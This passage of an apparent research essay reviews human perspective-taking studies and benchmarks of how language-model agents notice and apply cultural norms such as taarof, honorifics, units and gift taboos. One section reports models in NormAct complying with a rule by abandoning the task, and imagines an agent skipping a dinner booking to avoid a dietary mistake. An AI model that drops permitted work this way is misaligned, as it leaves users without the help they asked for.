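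In the test, 202 people in the United States each read 12 scenarios, one for each combination of four levels of quality and three goals for Ann: to be informative, to be kind, or both. They chose her reply from eight options, which combined "It was" or "It wasn't" with "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing". When told that she had both goals, they used more negation for bad performances than when told of either goal alone. Participants were never told that Ann wanted to make a good impression, yet the full model, which includes that goal, explained their choices at least 50,000 times better than any version with a goal removed, by a measure that penalises extra complexity. On a plain measure of fit, the version without kindness was nearly as good, explaining 96% of the variation against 97%. The full model's advantage was that it alone reproduced the crucial result, a preference for "wasn't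 terrible" about a truly bad poem.

When participants had both goals in mind, the weights that best fitted their answers were 0.36 for informing, 0.11 for being kind and 0.54 for how Ann came across. Yoon and colleagues suggest that such weights could differ between cultures, but they did not test this. They did not test register either, since all eight replies are equally formal.

In *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, Zhao gave people and language models English-language scenarios and found that models with at least 70 billion parameters replicated key effects from earlier research on human politeness.

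### When "no, thank you" is an opening move

In this model, Bob must also ask himself whether Ann was just being nice. People in Iran face this question all day because of taarof, a system of ritual politeness in which people decline what they want and offer what they don't expect anyone to take. At the end of a ride, a taxi driver may say "Be my guest this time", and the passenger should insist on paying. Similarly, an Iranian guest might answer the dinner invitation with "Please don't go to any trouble for me," and an agent handling the replies would remove him from the list if it took him literally.

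*We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl et al., 2025) tested models on 450 role-play scenarios about taarof, the Persian custom of ritual politeness. Each scenario gives the place, the two roles, some background and an opening remark, and the model replies freely. About 70% of the scenarios call for taarof, and in the rest it would be out of place. For example, when an employee offers everyone at a meeting a traditional tea, the chief executive should simply accept. GPT-4 judged whether each reply met a written expectation, and agreed with human judgments on 94% of a sample of 50.

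| | Taarof expected | Taarof out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| Five language models | 34–42% | 76–93% |

Each human group had 11 people, who answered 30 of the scenarios. Native speakers departed from the expected answer almost one time in five, so a model that scored 100% would be following the answer key more closely than Iranians do. The models scored much like the non-Iranians. A respondent who had never heard of taarof and always took people at their word would also do well in the right-hand column and badly in the left, so high scores in the right-hand column don't show that a model understands taarof.

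All five models date from 2024, and the percentages say little about the systems of late 2026. What moved the scores is more instructive. Putting the scenarios into Persian raised DeepSeek V3 from 36.6% to 68.6% where taarof was expected, and GPT-4o gained 33.1 points. Deleting the words "in Iran" from the English version made almost no difference to these larger models. They evidently had a good deal of relevant knowledge, and the name of the country did not bring it out, while the language did. That is unfortunate for the dinner, because a user in Oslo who writes to his agent in English about an Iranian guest supplies the weak cue and leaves out the strong one. (Persian wording may also help more directly, by giving the model polite phrases to continue.)

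Gohari Sadr and colleagues also ran the replies of one model, Llama 3, through a general politeness classifier. It rated 84.5% of them polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% did what taarof required. Thanking the taxi driver warmly and getting out is polite by most standards, but it leaves the driver unpaid. A developer who checked an agent's letters with such a classifier would find few problems.

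### Tests of honorifics

Honorifics are in one way easier to test than taarof, because a wrong verb ending is visible in the text. *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026) introduces J-PragEval, a benchmark for Japanese. In one of its four parts, the model reads a description of a relationship, such as a junior employee addressing a client's senior manager, and chooses the right verb form to complete an utterance. The other four options have the same meaning but the wrong register, so guessing would score 20%. The first release has 56 items for each feature, too few to distinguish models with similar scores. A score of 50% would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way. The developers wrote the items from a style guide and plan to add independent annotation by native speakers.

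*LoCar* (2026) evaluates in-car assistants on three Korean speech levels, including a formal polite style for first meetings and high respect, and the friendlier but still respectful *haeyo* style. *LoCar* notes that AI assistants often use *haeyo* by default. That style suits a car talking to its driver, but an agent that uses it in a user's first letter to a client's chairman is matching the formality to its own relationship with the user instead of the user's relationship with the chairman.

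Translating from English into Japanese comes closer to the agent's position, because English has no grammatical honorifics and an English sentence seldom shows which Japanese form it needs. *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for Japanese-English translation in both directions, explains that systems translating into Japanese are frequently too casual or misapply honorific speech unless something explicitly controls the formality. J-PragEval supplies the missing information by describing the relationship in each item. It therefore tests knowing the rule and applying it, but not the other two of the four steps, noticing and identifying.

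### Writing for a user whose rank the agent does not know

The user who typed "send the invitation" didn't state his relationship to the Datuk. The agent writes the words, but in Brown and Levinson's terms the user is S, the speaker, and the agent may not know his age, his job or whether he has met the Datuk before. The title shows what honour the guest holds, which settles the form of address, but it doesn't supply these missing details about the relationship. P is the Datuk's power over this particular user, and if the Datuk's company hopes to win a contract from the user's, the user may have more power even though the title still belongs in the greeting.

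The best evidence is what the user has written to the guest. If his last three emails began "Dear Datuk", the agent can begin the same way. The guest's own emails are a worse guide, because copying their style works only when the two people address each other alike. A senior man may write "Hi Erik" and expect "Dear Datuk" in return, and a mistake does the most harm in unequal relationships like this one. Under Brown and Gilman's rule about who may propose the familiar form, the agent can accept an offer such as "Please call me Ahmad" on the user's behalf, but it shouldn't suggest first names to a senior guest.

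Always choosing the most formal option is also risky. Pizziconi points out that keeping a deferential distance when a speaker could have been more casual has unwelcome implications of its own. An old friend who receives "We would be honoured" may wonder whether he has offended the sender. If the old friend and the Datuk are both on the guest list, a single invitation can't suit both. Formality is easier to excuse in a group message, and Hoebe noted that an audience can make speakers more formal. Still, sending two different invitations would avoid the problem.

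The agent must also work out how to refer to people other than the reader. A Japanese employee who mentions her director to a client normally uses humble forms for him, although she would use respectful ones inside the office. An agent drafting her letter to the client has to know that the director belongs to her company and the client doesn't. A list of job titles would not be enough, because rank alone would require respectful forms in both settings.

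The right register also depends heavily on who signs the invitation. If the user signs it, the wrong register seems to show what he thinks of the guest. If it comes openly from an assistant writing for him, the speaker is the assistant, who has never met any of the guests, and they would all expect a formal letter.

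## Why people who know another's perspective fail to use it

An assistant may know that a guest keeps halal, want him to enjoy the evening, and still book a restaurant known for its pork ribs. Psychologists call this an egocentric error, which means interpreting or acting from one's own knowledge or defaults when another person's should count. *Why are listeners sometimes (but not always) egocentric?* (Wang, Ciranova and colleagues, 2020) gives a public example. In 2017 Prue Leith, a judge on *The Great British Bake Off*, congratulated the winner on Twitter hours before viewers in Britain saw the result, because she forgot that she was in a time zone ahead of theirs. She understood time zones but didn't use that knowledge when she wrote the message.

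Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people know, believe and want. Children have an adult-like version of it by age six, according to *Limits on theory of mind use in adults* (Keysar, Lin and Barr, 2003). Adults certainly have the ability, so it is puzzling that they don't reliably use it.

### The director task

Most of the evidence comes from a game called the director task. In the version described in *Taking Perspective in Conversation* (Keysar, Barr and colleagues, 2000), two people sit on opposite sides of a set of shelves with 16 slots. One of them, the director, secretly works for the experimenters and follows a script. The other, the participant, can see every object on the shelves, but some slots are closed on the director's side. The director has a photograph of how the objects should end up and tells the participant which ones to move. During practice they swap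 roles for one round, so the participant knows what the director can't see.

At some point the director gives an instruction that fits two objects, such as "Now put the small candle above it." The participant sees three candles, but the smallest is in a closed slot where the director can't see it, so the director must mean the smaller of the other two. In control trials a toy monkey replaces the smallest candle, and only one object fits the instruction.

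Twenty people each did six test trials and six control trials. They reached for the hidden object in 23% of the test trials and in none of the control trials. In 6% of the test trials they stopped themselves in time, and in 17% they picked the object up and moved it. An eye tracker showed that they looked at the hidden object about 0.6 seconds before the right one, on average, and that its presence delayed their final decision by about 1.4 seconds. Some of them may have lost track of which slots were closed, so Keysar and colleagues repeated the experiment with 40 people who had put the objects in the closed slots themselves. These participants still reached for the hidden object 20% of the time.

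In the 2003 experiments, participants hid the competing object in an opaque bag. *Conversational expectations account for apparent limits on theory of mind use* (Hawkins and Goodman, 2016) reports that 71% of them tried to move it at least once in four opportunities, and that participants did so in 30% of cases overall. The 30% is the fairer measure, since a single error puts someone among the 71%. Errors did not fall even when the director was given a false belief about what was in the bag, which should have made the difference in perspective hard to miss. FORRT's *Limits on theory of mind use in adults*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the study, which succeeded.

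### Calculating, storing and using a perspective

The psychologist Ian Apperly divides this kind of reasoning into three stages: calculating what someone else sees, knows or wants, storing the result, and using it to explain, predict or interpret what that person does. An assistant arranging the dinner calculates when she concludes from the prayer note that a guest probably keeps halal. She stores that conclusion while she compares restaurants, and uses it when she rejects the ribs. An agent's first three steps (noticing the cue, identifying the practice and knowing the rule) correspond roughly to calculating, and applying the rule corresponds to using. The agent stores the result in its context and notes.

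Wang and colleagues argue that adults in the director task make mistakes mainly in using the director's perspective. Working out that perspective is easy, since anyone can see which slots are closed. In an earlier experiment, people made no more errors when they had to work out how an object looked from the director's side than when they only had to work out whether she could see it. Having to remember the perspective can cause errors too. Eight- and ten-year-olds made more errors when they had to remember which objects the director knew about, but adults doing the standard task can look at the shelves again at any time.

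To test this, Wang and colleagues gave 68 students a computer version of the task. All of them saw the shelves from the director's side and heard that she couldn't ask for anything she couldn't see. One group heard only that if she asked for "the short torch", they would have to consider her perspective. The other group heard the full inference: they might be tempted to move the shortest torch, but she couldn't see it, so she must mean the middle one. People chose the hidden object in 55.84% of test trials without this worked example and in 5.48% with it.

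Many people seem to have been able to make the inference but often didn't. After their first correct choice, those who hadn't heard the example still made egocentric errors about half the time, and those who had heard it made some too. If the example had helped only by explaining the game better, people who had got one trial right should have kept getting them right. A few of the first correct choices may have been lucky guesses.

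A second experiment, with 100 students, separated the two parts of the example.

| What people heard about "the short torch" | Egocentric errors |
|---|---|
| They would have to consider her perspective | 37.67% |
| She can't mean the shortest torch | 21.04% |
| She must mean the middle torch | 13.03% |
| Both of the last two | 9.05% |

Explaining what the director must mean made a significant difference. Warning people against relying on their own view did not, but with only about 25 people in each group, the drop from 38% to 21% may still reflect a real effect. The least effective instruction was "consider her perspective", which sounds the most sensible but doesn't tell people what follows from that perspective. Telling an assistant who is choosing a restaurant to "be mindful of our guests' culture" may help just as little.

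In *Why are there limits on theory of mind use?* (2010), Apperly and his colleagues found that adults made fewer errors when they followed an arbitrary rule than when they used the speaker's perspective. The rule was to ignore slots with a grey background, which were the ones the speaker couldn't see, so both methods gave the same answers. People evidently find a rule easier to use than a perspective. A host choosing a restaurant could therefore turn "one guest keeps halal" into "only look at places on this list" before comparing menus.

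### Hurry, distraction and culture

If using another person's perspective takes effort, people should make more errors when they are short of time or attention. *Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment* (Epley, Keysar and colleagues, 2004) proposes that people start from their own view and adjust it in steps until it seems plausible for the other person. They tend to stop too early, so the result is biased towards their own view.

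In one experiment, 96 students read 12 short stories about a man called Tom. In one story, Tom has either loved or hated a comedian's show, and he leaves a message telling a friend to see "how hilarious he really is". The friend doesn't know what Tom thought of the show, so he should hear the message the same way in both versions. Students who had three seconds to answer expected the listener to hear sarcasm in 66% of the messages when the students knew things had gone badly, and in 28% when they knew things had gone well. Among students told to take their time, the figures were 50% and 45%.

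Rewarding accuracy also helped. Epley and colleagues had 61 students taste Coke and Pepsi, knowing which was which, and guess what percentage of people could tell them apart without being told. In a separate test, about half could. The students' average guess was 64.8% without a reward and 54.4% when the most accurate guess would win a $50 gift certificate.

These students had to work out what someone else would think, so the results don't show directly that hurry interferes with using a perspective one already knows. The theory of step-by-step adjustment is also less secure than the findings about Tom. Other psychologists later failed to confirm that time pressure makes a starting point influence ordinary numerical estimates more strongly.

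*Reflexively mindblind* (Lin, Keysar and Epley, 2010) provides more direct evidence. People followed a speaker's instructions in the director task, and those with less working memory (the capacity to hold information in mind while using it) were worse at taking the speaker's intention into account. Doing a second task that demanded attention also made people worse at this.

The evidence on culture is mixed. In *The effect of culture on perspective taking* (2007), Shali Wu and Boaz Keysar compared Chinese and American players of the game. The Americans often ignored their partner's perspective completely, while the Chinese players almost never did. Wu and Keysar suggested that a culture of interdependence trains people to attend to others. In 2013 they and two colleagues reported that the hidden object at first distracted both groups equally, but the Chinese participants corrected themselves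 sooner and more effectively. But in 2019 Wang and colleagues found similar egocentric biases in Taiwanese and British adults. Taiwanese students may not behave like the Chinese students in the earlier experiments, so the findings don't strictly conflict, but they cast doubt on a general difference between East Asians and Westerners.

### Whether the errors are really failures

Hawkins and Goodman think that participants in the director task were reasoning quite well about an unhelpful speaker. When both people know that some objects are hidden, a cooperative speaker takes care to be precise, and a listener who expects precision will choose whatever fits the words best. Hawkins and Goodman tested this online with pairs of real participants. Partners tried to move the hidden object in 43% of cases when directors had to send the original scripted instructions, and in 24% when directors could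 write their own. The second figure fell to 10% after Hawkins and Goodman set aside the two hardest items. Directors who wrote their own instructions used phrases like "block with the blue writing", and none of them wrote "the bottom block".

Participants made errors mainly when the words fitted the hidden object better than the intended one. When the scripted word was "eraser", 75% of participants went for a hidden pencil eraser instead of the whiteboard eraser that the director could see. When it was "glasses", none of six participants went for a hidden glasses case instead of the sunglasses.

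So listeners rely on speakers to choose their words well, and this usually works. But that doesn't fully excuse their mistakes, because the error rate was still 24% with natural instructions, even though participants knew the director couldn't see the hidden object. Relying on the speaker is even riskier for the dinner errand. A user who asks for "a nice gift for the office" and has never heard of the taboo against giving clocks has no reason to choose words that rule them out.

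In 2003, Joy Hanna, Michael Tanenhaus and John Trueswell objected that the shelves are unnatural because people normally build common ground gradually as they talk. In their eye-tracking experiments, listeners preferred objects they shared with the speaker to identical private ones from the earliest moments, although the private objects still attracted some looks. In *Common ground and perspective-taking in real-time language processing*, Tanenhaus calls the evidence for egocentric behaviour "striking" but describes the intrusions of private knowledge as only "seemingly inappropriate".

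Daphna Heller, Christopher Parisien and Suzanne Stevenson (2016) proposed a model that can accommodate both sets of results. A listener considers two sets of objects at once, the ones he shares with the speaker and all the ones he can see himself, and gives some weight to each. In simplified form:

P(o | w) = α · P(o | w, shared) + (1 − α) · P(o | w, own)

Here w is what the speaker said, o is an object she might mean, and α is the weight the listener gives to common ground. Suppose, for illustration, that α is 0.7. In the candle trial, the speaker's words fit the middle candle best in the shared view and the smallest candle, which is hidden from her, best in the listener's own view, so the hidden candle gets a probability of 0.3. If the hidden candle were identical to the right one, his own view would be split evenly between them, and the hidden candle would get 0.15. The toy monkey would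 get zero because it doesn't fit the words. The same listener can therefore look very egocentric in one experiment and hardly egocentric in another, depending on how well the hidden object fits the words.

Rubio-Fernández (2016), in *The director task*, doubts that doing well in the task requires theory of mind. A participant can succeed by ignoring the closed slots, which takes only selective attention. Earlier researchers replaced the director with a picture of a camera and found that people performed about the same.

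Rubio-Fernández had 21 pairs play a game in which a director asked a follower for objects. They played on two computers, each showing four cells. One cell was grey, and the players understood that the director saw nothing in it. Halfway through, the program secretly moved the grey cell on the director's screen, so that she could see an object that should have been hidden, such as a blue fish. She would then ask for "the orange fish" when "the fish" should have been enough. Sixteen of the 21 followers suspected that she could sometimes see the hidden object. Four of the other five had been trying to ignore the grey cell. By the usual measures those four would have counted as excellent perspective-takers, although they were thinking less about the director than the others were.

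This is a good reason not to count a glance at a hidden object as an egocentric error. It is a weaker reason when people pick the object up, because that is a mistake whatever they were thinking about.

People can also take account of a speaker's identity extremely quickly. In *The Neural Integration of Speaker and Message*, Van Berkum, van den Brink and colleagues (2008) recorded the brain responses of 24 Dutch listeners to sentences that either suited the speaker or didn't. The mismatches included "I have a large tattoo on my back" in an upper-class accent and a small child's remark about drinking wine before bed. They affected listeners' brain responses within 200 to 300 milliseconds of the start of the word that created the mismatch. People show the same type of response to a word that makes no sense in its sentence, such as "sour" in "Dutch trains are sour". Van Berkum and colleagues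 conclude that listeners consider who is speaking while they work out what a sentence means, not afterwards.

That seems to contradict the idea that people begin with their own perspective and correct it later, but the tasks make different demands. Someone who hears about the tattoo has no view of his own to set aside, whereas the participant with the candles can see one that fits better than the correct one. The speed also depends on stereotypes, since most of the odd sentences merely went against Dutch expectations, such as that women don't go fishing. A host who hears a guest's accent may assume almost at once that the guest doesn't eat pork, and be wrong.

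Wu and Cai (2024), in *Speaker effects in language comprehension*, argue that listeners start with broad expectations about a group and refine them as they learn about the person. An assistant who has just met the guests knows little about them beyond their group, and if she relies on that alone, she will infer constraints that some of them don't have.

### Five predictions for agents

If agents resemble people in the relevant ways, these findings suggest when agents will miss a constraint.

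1. Knowing a rule will not ensure its use. An agent that correctly answers the question "Is a clock a good present for a Chinese family?" will sometimes order the clock anyway. To test this, researchers need to ask the question and set the errand separately, and then count failures only for rules the agent knows. Miao and colleagues' finding that models could name a user's country and still give the temperature in the wrong units fits this prediction.

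2. A prompt to consider the other person will recover much of the loss. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the wording will matter a great deal. "Consider the guests' perspective" should help less than "For each gift, check whether any guest would object, and drop it if so." If nothing helps except stating the rule, the agent probably didn't know it.

3. Competing demands will raise misses. Researchers could keep the guests, the cue and the clock the same, and add a budget, a delivery deadline and 40 more products to compare. The agent should then buy the clock more often, although nothing about the guests has changed.

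4. Errors will fall towards the system's own defaults. Epley and colleagues' students didn't err at random but towards what they themselves knew. An agent that gets the register of an invitation wrong should likewise err towards the register it normally uses. Researchers would have to find that default first, by running the same errand without any cues. If the errors were scattered evenly around the right answer, the prediction would be wrong.

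5. Misses will peak when the best literal match breaks the constraint. Suppose the user asks for "something handsome for a desk, not too expensive", and the discounted clock fits that description better than anything else in the shop. The agent should buy it more often than it would buy an ugly, overpriced clock, although both are equally unsuitable. A test in which the forbidden option is also a poor match will make agents look more careful than they are.

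In terms of Heller and colleagues' formula, a good prompt raises α and competing demands lower it. A close literal match makes the wrong option more likely at any given α.

### Whether findings about people carry over to models

The argument that they do carry over goes like this:

1. People in the director task go wrong although they have the information they need. Using it takes a further inference, and a more obvious answer competes with the right one.
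2. Language models learn from text that people wrote, and developers then train them to do what users ask. Both kinds of training make the obvious response to a common request very likely.
3. A fact that a model learned in training, or that appears in its context, affects an action only if the model brings it to bear at that moment. A request for a gift doesn't tell it to.
4. An errand with an unstated cultural constraint has the same structure as the director task, since a fact about somebody else rules out an option that fits the words.
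5. So agents should make the same kind of error under the same conditions.

The first premise still holds after Hawkins and Goodman's criticism, but in a modified form. If people make errors partly because they trust speakers to be precise, models may well come to do the same, since most of the writers they learn from chose their words with some care. The third premise shows only that agents can fail in this way, not how often they do.

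Even for people, the evidence for the fourth premise is incomplete. In the director task, the participant only has to work out what the person giving the instructions could mean, given her perspective. In the dinner example, the relevant perspective belongs to a guest who isn't in the conversation and whose needs the user may not know about. Taking that guest's perspective seems harder, but none of these experiments tested it.

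There are also good reasons to doubt the conclusion, since many of the human errors seem to come from limits that a model may not share. A student with three seconds to answer can't think for long, and a participant with a second task has less attention to spare. An agent can reread the whole email thread and write several pages of reasoning before it buys anything, and it could go through Wang and colleagues' worked inference for every product. Anthropic reports that models recall less accurately as their context grows, so competing demands might still make them miss more cues. But they could be failing to retrieve a cue rather than failing to use it, which would need a different remedy.

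A model also lacks the kind of personal viewpoint that the participant with the candles has. People partly understand others by imagining themselves in the same position, which lets their own knowledge influence the answer. A model has learned from millions of writers in different positions, and its default is whatever its training made most likely for a particular wording. That default can change sharply with the language, as it did when Gohari Sadr and colleagues translated their taarof scenarios into Persian. An agent's errors might therefore tend towards one default in English and another in Persian, so researchers would have to test the fourth prediction separately in each language.

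It isn't clear that models have a theory of mind to neglect. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) describe the evidence as mixed and note that more tests haven't brought agreement. The five predictions concern only behaviour, so they could hold for a model that represents nobody's mind. An agent might also avoid every clock because someone had filtered clocks out of the search results, much as four of Rubio-Fernández's followers tried to ignore a grey square.

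Some of the predictions could also come true without being much evidence that the agent resembles people. Almost any system that weighs evidence imperfectly will make more mistakes when the wrong answer looks better, as a spam filter does with a well-written scam. The first two predictions together would be stronger evidence, because an agent that states the rule when asked, breaks it during the errand, and follows it once a prompt spells out what to check is behaving much like Wang and colleagues' students.

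Developers can also train a model on these failures, so an error that is common in one version may be rare in the next. Human listeners have been more consistent. Hawkins and Goodman's participants in 2016, given the old scripted instructions, did no better than Keysar's participants in 2003.

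## Models that identify a culture and do not act on it

Miao and colleagues' work on units of measurement can be used to check the first prediction, that knowing a rule will not ensure its use. The right answer is hard to dispute because anyone can look up which temperature scale the French use. A French user who is told that a room is at 77 degrees has clearly been given the wrong answer.

### Naming the country and choosing the unit

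Their dataset, CAPRI, contains 4,992 short English conversations between a user and a chatbot about a picture. In one, a user asks customer support about a thermometer that shows both Fahrenheit and Celsius, gives his name and phone number, and then asks for the temperature. If he is called Antoine and his number has the French format, the chatbot should answer in Celsius. Other conversations end with a question about a distance, a speed, the size of a room or the price of a chair. Each script has versions for up to ten countries (Brazil, China, France, India, Iran, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Britain and the United States), which differ only in the details that hint at the country.

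Each conversation comes at six levels of cue:

1. the final question on its own;
2. a conversation with neutral details, such as "an online platform";
3. a conversation that stops after one cue;
4. a conversation that stops after two cues;
5. the full conversation with both cues;
6. the neutral conversation plus a statement such as "I am from France".

At every level, the models named the user's country and, as a separate task, answered his question. Miao and colleagues checked only the unit in the answer. The instructions for the second task asked for an answer that suited the user's cultural background, so this test is easier than the dinner errand, in which the agent is not told that culture matters.

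Without cues, the models almost never named the right country, and they used the right unit 30% to 60% of the time. A single cue raised identification to about 80%, and two cues made it almost perfect. Use of the correct units rose far more slowly and still lagged when the country was obvious. Once the user stated his country, the gap narrowed for every model family except Meta's Llama, which seemed unable to connect the country with its units. Llama's errors may therefore have come from lacking the rule, whereas the other models' errors came mostly from not applying it.

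Most of the ten countries use the metric system, so a program that ignored the conversation and always answered in metric units and US dollars would be right in about 74% of the conversations that have a correct unit. A model could therefore score in the seventies on units without adapting to anyone. Models scored lower on units than on identifying the country, even though units are in one way easier: a model that mistakes a Brazilian for a Portuguese person will still be right to give the temperature in Celsius.

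Without cues, the models' defaults don't match the habits of any one country. When asked for the user's country, the models mostly answered, correctly, that it was unknown. When they did name a country, it was most often the United States, and the larger of two Qwen models from Alibaba chose it 94% of the time. But the same models mostly measured in metric units, which Americans seldom use, while Google's Gemini gave every price in dollars.

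Miao and colleagues translated 63 conversations about prices into Korean, French and Portuguese, which made the user's country very easy to guess. The larger Qwen model still answered in dollars 29% of the time without other cues, and 5% of the time with both cues.

The researchers also asked about words with no fixed meaning, such as whether a clock shows "evening" or "night". The models' answers varied more between countries as cues accumulated, but this did not necessarily mean that the models were adapting to each culture. In Gemini's answers for ten clocks, one cue moved the boundary between evening and night in the same direction for nine of the ten countries, without making the answers more specific to each country.

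### Telling a model to work out the background first

The models chose better units when they could reason in writing before answering. They improved much more when the instructions told them to infer the user's background first. The best reasoning model in each family then did at least as well at units as at naming the country. This fits the prediction that a prompt to consider the other person recovers much of the loss. It also fits the finding that wording matters, since the instructions already included a general request to suit the user's culture, and the models improved when the instructions also told them to infer what that culture was.

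Small models gained less. Miao and colleagues searched the written reasoning for passages that used the user's background to choose the unit, such as "the user is from China, so maybe km/h". Under the more explicit instructions, they found such passages in 3% of answers from the smallest Gemma model, 37% from the next size up and 93% from the largest. Their search missed some reasoning that made the connection without an explicit linking word such as "so".

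People from the ten countries also played the chatbot, with both cues present. They chose the right unit in 91.2% of 737 conversations with users from their own country, so the cues were clear enough. With American users, they were right in only 75.0% of 124 conversations. The second figure is the better comparison, because a model doesn't share the user's habits either. Both figures are probably too high, since Miao and colleagues removed annotators who got most of their answers wrong.

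CAPRI leaves out much of what makes the dinner difficult. It tests units, which are not norms, and using the wrong unit doesn't offend anyone. A person's country is also a much better guide to their units than to their diet. Most of the models tested were small, and the only commercial one, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, is built for speed, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about the leading systems of late 2026.

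### Reaching the goal and breaking the norm

Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *NormAct*, tested stronger models and had them plan actions instead of answering questions. They put GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro in 550 simulated scenes. A model saw each scene from a character's point of view, received an ordinary goal such as going to a bin across the road, and chose from a fixed menu of actions, such as walking to something, picking it up or speaking to someone. It could reach every goal either by following a norm or by breaking one. To get to the bin, for example, it could use a pedestrian crossing that was in view or walk straight across the road.

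Without any hint, the models reached the goal in 67.4% of trials and followed the norm in 24.7%. In 779 of the 1,650 trials, they did what the user asked but broke the norm. Zhao and colleagues then repeated the scenes with hints. A broad reminder, such as "Please follow traffic rules", raised compliance to 43.9%, and stating the rule raised it to 63.8%. The traffic reminder doesn't mention crossings, so the models must have supplied that part themselves. They kept out of a private bedroom in 0.7% of trials without a hint and 71.3% when given the rule, so they could know how to comply and still not do it.

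To find out what was missing, Zhao and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro several other kinds of help.

| What Gemini 3 Pro received | Goal reached | Norm followed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 77.6% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Five general norms from a database | 83.6% | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| A broad reminder | 78.9% | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| A norm that a small model wrote from the picture | 74.2% | 50.2% | 46.0% |
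| A description of the relevant facts | 67.5% | 67.1% | 50.2% |
| The rule itself | 74.9% | 70.4% | 59.6% |

The description told Gemini, for instance, that there was a marked crossing between it and the bin. This helped almost as much as stating a rule, even though the description didn't state one. If Gemini had lacked the rule about crossings, mentioning the crossing would not have supplied it. General norms from a database of more than 150,000 entries made hardly any difference. These results suggest that, of the four steps, noticing failed most often and knowing the rule failed much less often.

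That conclusion is a little too simple. Some of the descriptions also hinted at what the model should do. The one for the bedroom included an instruction to consider whether to go in even though the door was open, which is close to giving the answer. Nobody checked whether the five retrieved norms suited the scene, so the problem may have been the search rather than supplying norms. The experiment also doesn't show whether a model overlooked the crossing in the picture or saw it and attached no importance to it. The second possibility matters more for an agent that works with emails, because it has less trouble seeing its cues.

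The models also had trouble applying the rule, breaking it in more than a third of trials even after reading it. Sometimes they followed it but failed the task. In one type of scene, the character is lost and has to ask for directions without interrupting a conversation. Stating the rule raised compliance from 68.7% to 92.7%, but the share of trials in which the models both complied and reached the goal fell from 56.0% to 42.7%. Some of them seem to have avoided interrupting anyone by not asking for directions at all. Similarly, an agent that knows about halal food might avoid choosing the wrong restaurant by not booking the dinner.

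Without a hint, models never followed two of the norms: putting a mop back after cleaning the floor, and washing a bowl after eating from it. Both actions come after the goal is reached, and a trial ended once the model judged that it had finished. An agent arranging the dinner could likewise miss anything due afterwards, such as a thank-you letter to the Datuk.

Most of these norms are everyday etiquette, such as waiting in line, asking before taking a host's drinks and offering an older person the seat. Zhao and colleagues don't regard them as universal, but few depend on knowing which community someone belongs to. NormAct therefore reveals little about the second of the four steps, identifying the community. It does show that models can overlook norms that appear countless times in their training data. With the taboo against giving clocks, models could also fail because they haven't learned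 it.

### Taboos that a model recognises and breaks

He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 2,021 taboos from 77 countries and territories for *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models*. One is giving a green hat to a Chinese man, which implies that his wife is unfaithful. They asked models directly whether such a gift was acceptable, and separately asked ordinary-sounding questions that led towards the taboo without mentioning it. In English, GPT-4o-mini recognised the taboo but broke it in 68% of cases, and recognised and respected it in only 27%.

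GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and newer models may well do better. Of these tests, this one comes closest to asking a model about a cultural convention and then giving it a task that depends on that convention. It can't show what happened to the model's knowledge between the question and the task.

### What a false statement does inside a model

*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) looked for that knowledge inside three open models with 8 to 27 billion parameters. Its benchmark, CultureLens, has 9,261 situations from 75 countries. In one, a birthday guest hands the host a present, and the model has to advise the host. In Indonesia, the host should set the present aside, because people there don't usually open a gift when they receive it.

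With the country named, the models chose the better of two options in 76% to 87% of situations, but the advice they wrote for themselves matched the local norm in only 58% to 75%. Arif and colleagues take this to mean that models choose the right behaviour far more often than they produce it. But a model can get half of the two-option questions right by guessing. If it knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, its accuracy a will be

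a = k + (1 − k)/2, so k = 2a − 1

After this correction, Llama, Gemma and Qwen score 51%, 67% and 75%, against 58%, 63% and 75% for the advice they wrote, so the gap almost disappears. The correction is crude because it assumes that models guess at random, which they don't, but it makes this comparison weak evidence that the models have knowledge they don't use.

In their other, much stronger experiment, Arif and colleagues added a false statement about the country, for example that Indonesians open presents straight away. The share of good advice fell to 17.6% for Llama, 16.2% for Gemma and 42.9% for Qwen. Language models draw on earlier text through a mechanism called attention. The researchers then blocked attention to the false sentence alone to see what the model would have written if it could not use that sentence.

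In situations that Llama had handled correctly from the country's name, it gave good advice 25.5% of the time after reading the false statement and 88.9% of the time when the statement was blocked. The corresponding figures for Gemma were 17.6% and 85.7%. Blocking the statement helped far less in situations the models had initially got wrong. Evidently, the models retained their information about Indonesia, but the false statement kept them from using it in their answers.

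This shows that a correct answer can be available in a model without affecting what it writes. In CAPRI, however, no false statement competed with the right unit, so a model might use dollars for some other reason.

The models' advice depended heavily on how the false statement was presented. When Arif and colleagues attributed it to a guide to local customs, the rate of good advice fell to between 5% and 7.5%. When they added that the user doubted it, the rate rose to 43% for Llama, 60% for Gemma and 91% for Qwen. An agent that looks up gift customs on travel sites will mostly find claims that seem to come from a guide.

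CultureLens also found that when no country was named, the models' advice matched the norms of five English-speaking countries 22 to 26 percentage points more often than those of the other countries. Naming the country reduced the difference to between 7 and 9 points. Arif and colleagues also measured how much naming a country changed a model's internal state just before it answered, and "the United States" changed it least in all three models. So the default for manners was broadly American, although the default for temperature in CAPRI was not.

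Arif and colleagues trained the models to resist false statements, and the models then gave good advice in 85% to 93% of cases despite them. The same training made the models 5 to 7 points worse when the statement was true. The researchers warn that such a model might dismiss a person who describes a real custom of their own community. That would be a serious fault in an agent when a guest explains what he eats.

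Some errors come from inaccurate knowledge rather than unused knowledge. According to *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026), four frontier models estimated differences between societies at less than half their measured size. The human data came from convenience samples, so the measured differences are also inexact. A model that underestimates how much manners differ between countries has less basis for departing from its default.

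### Writing the norm down first

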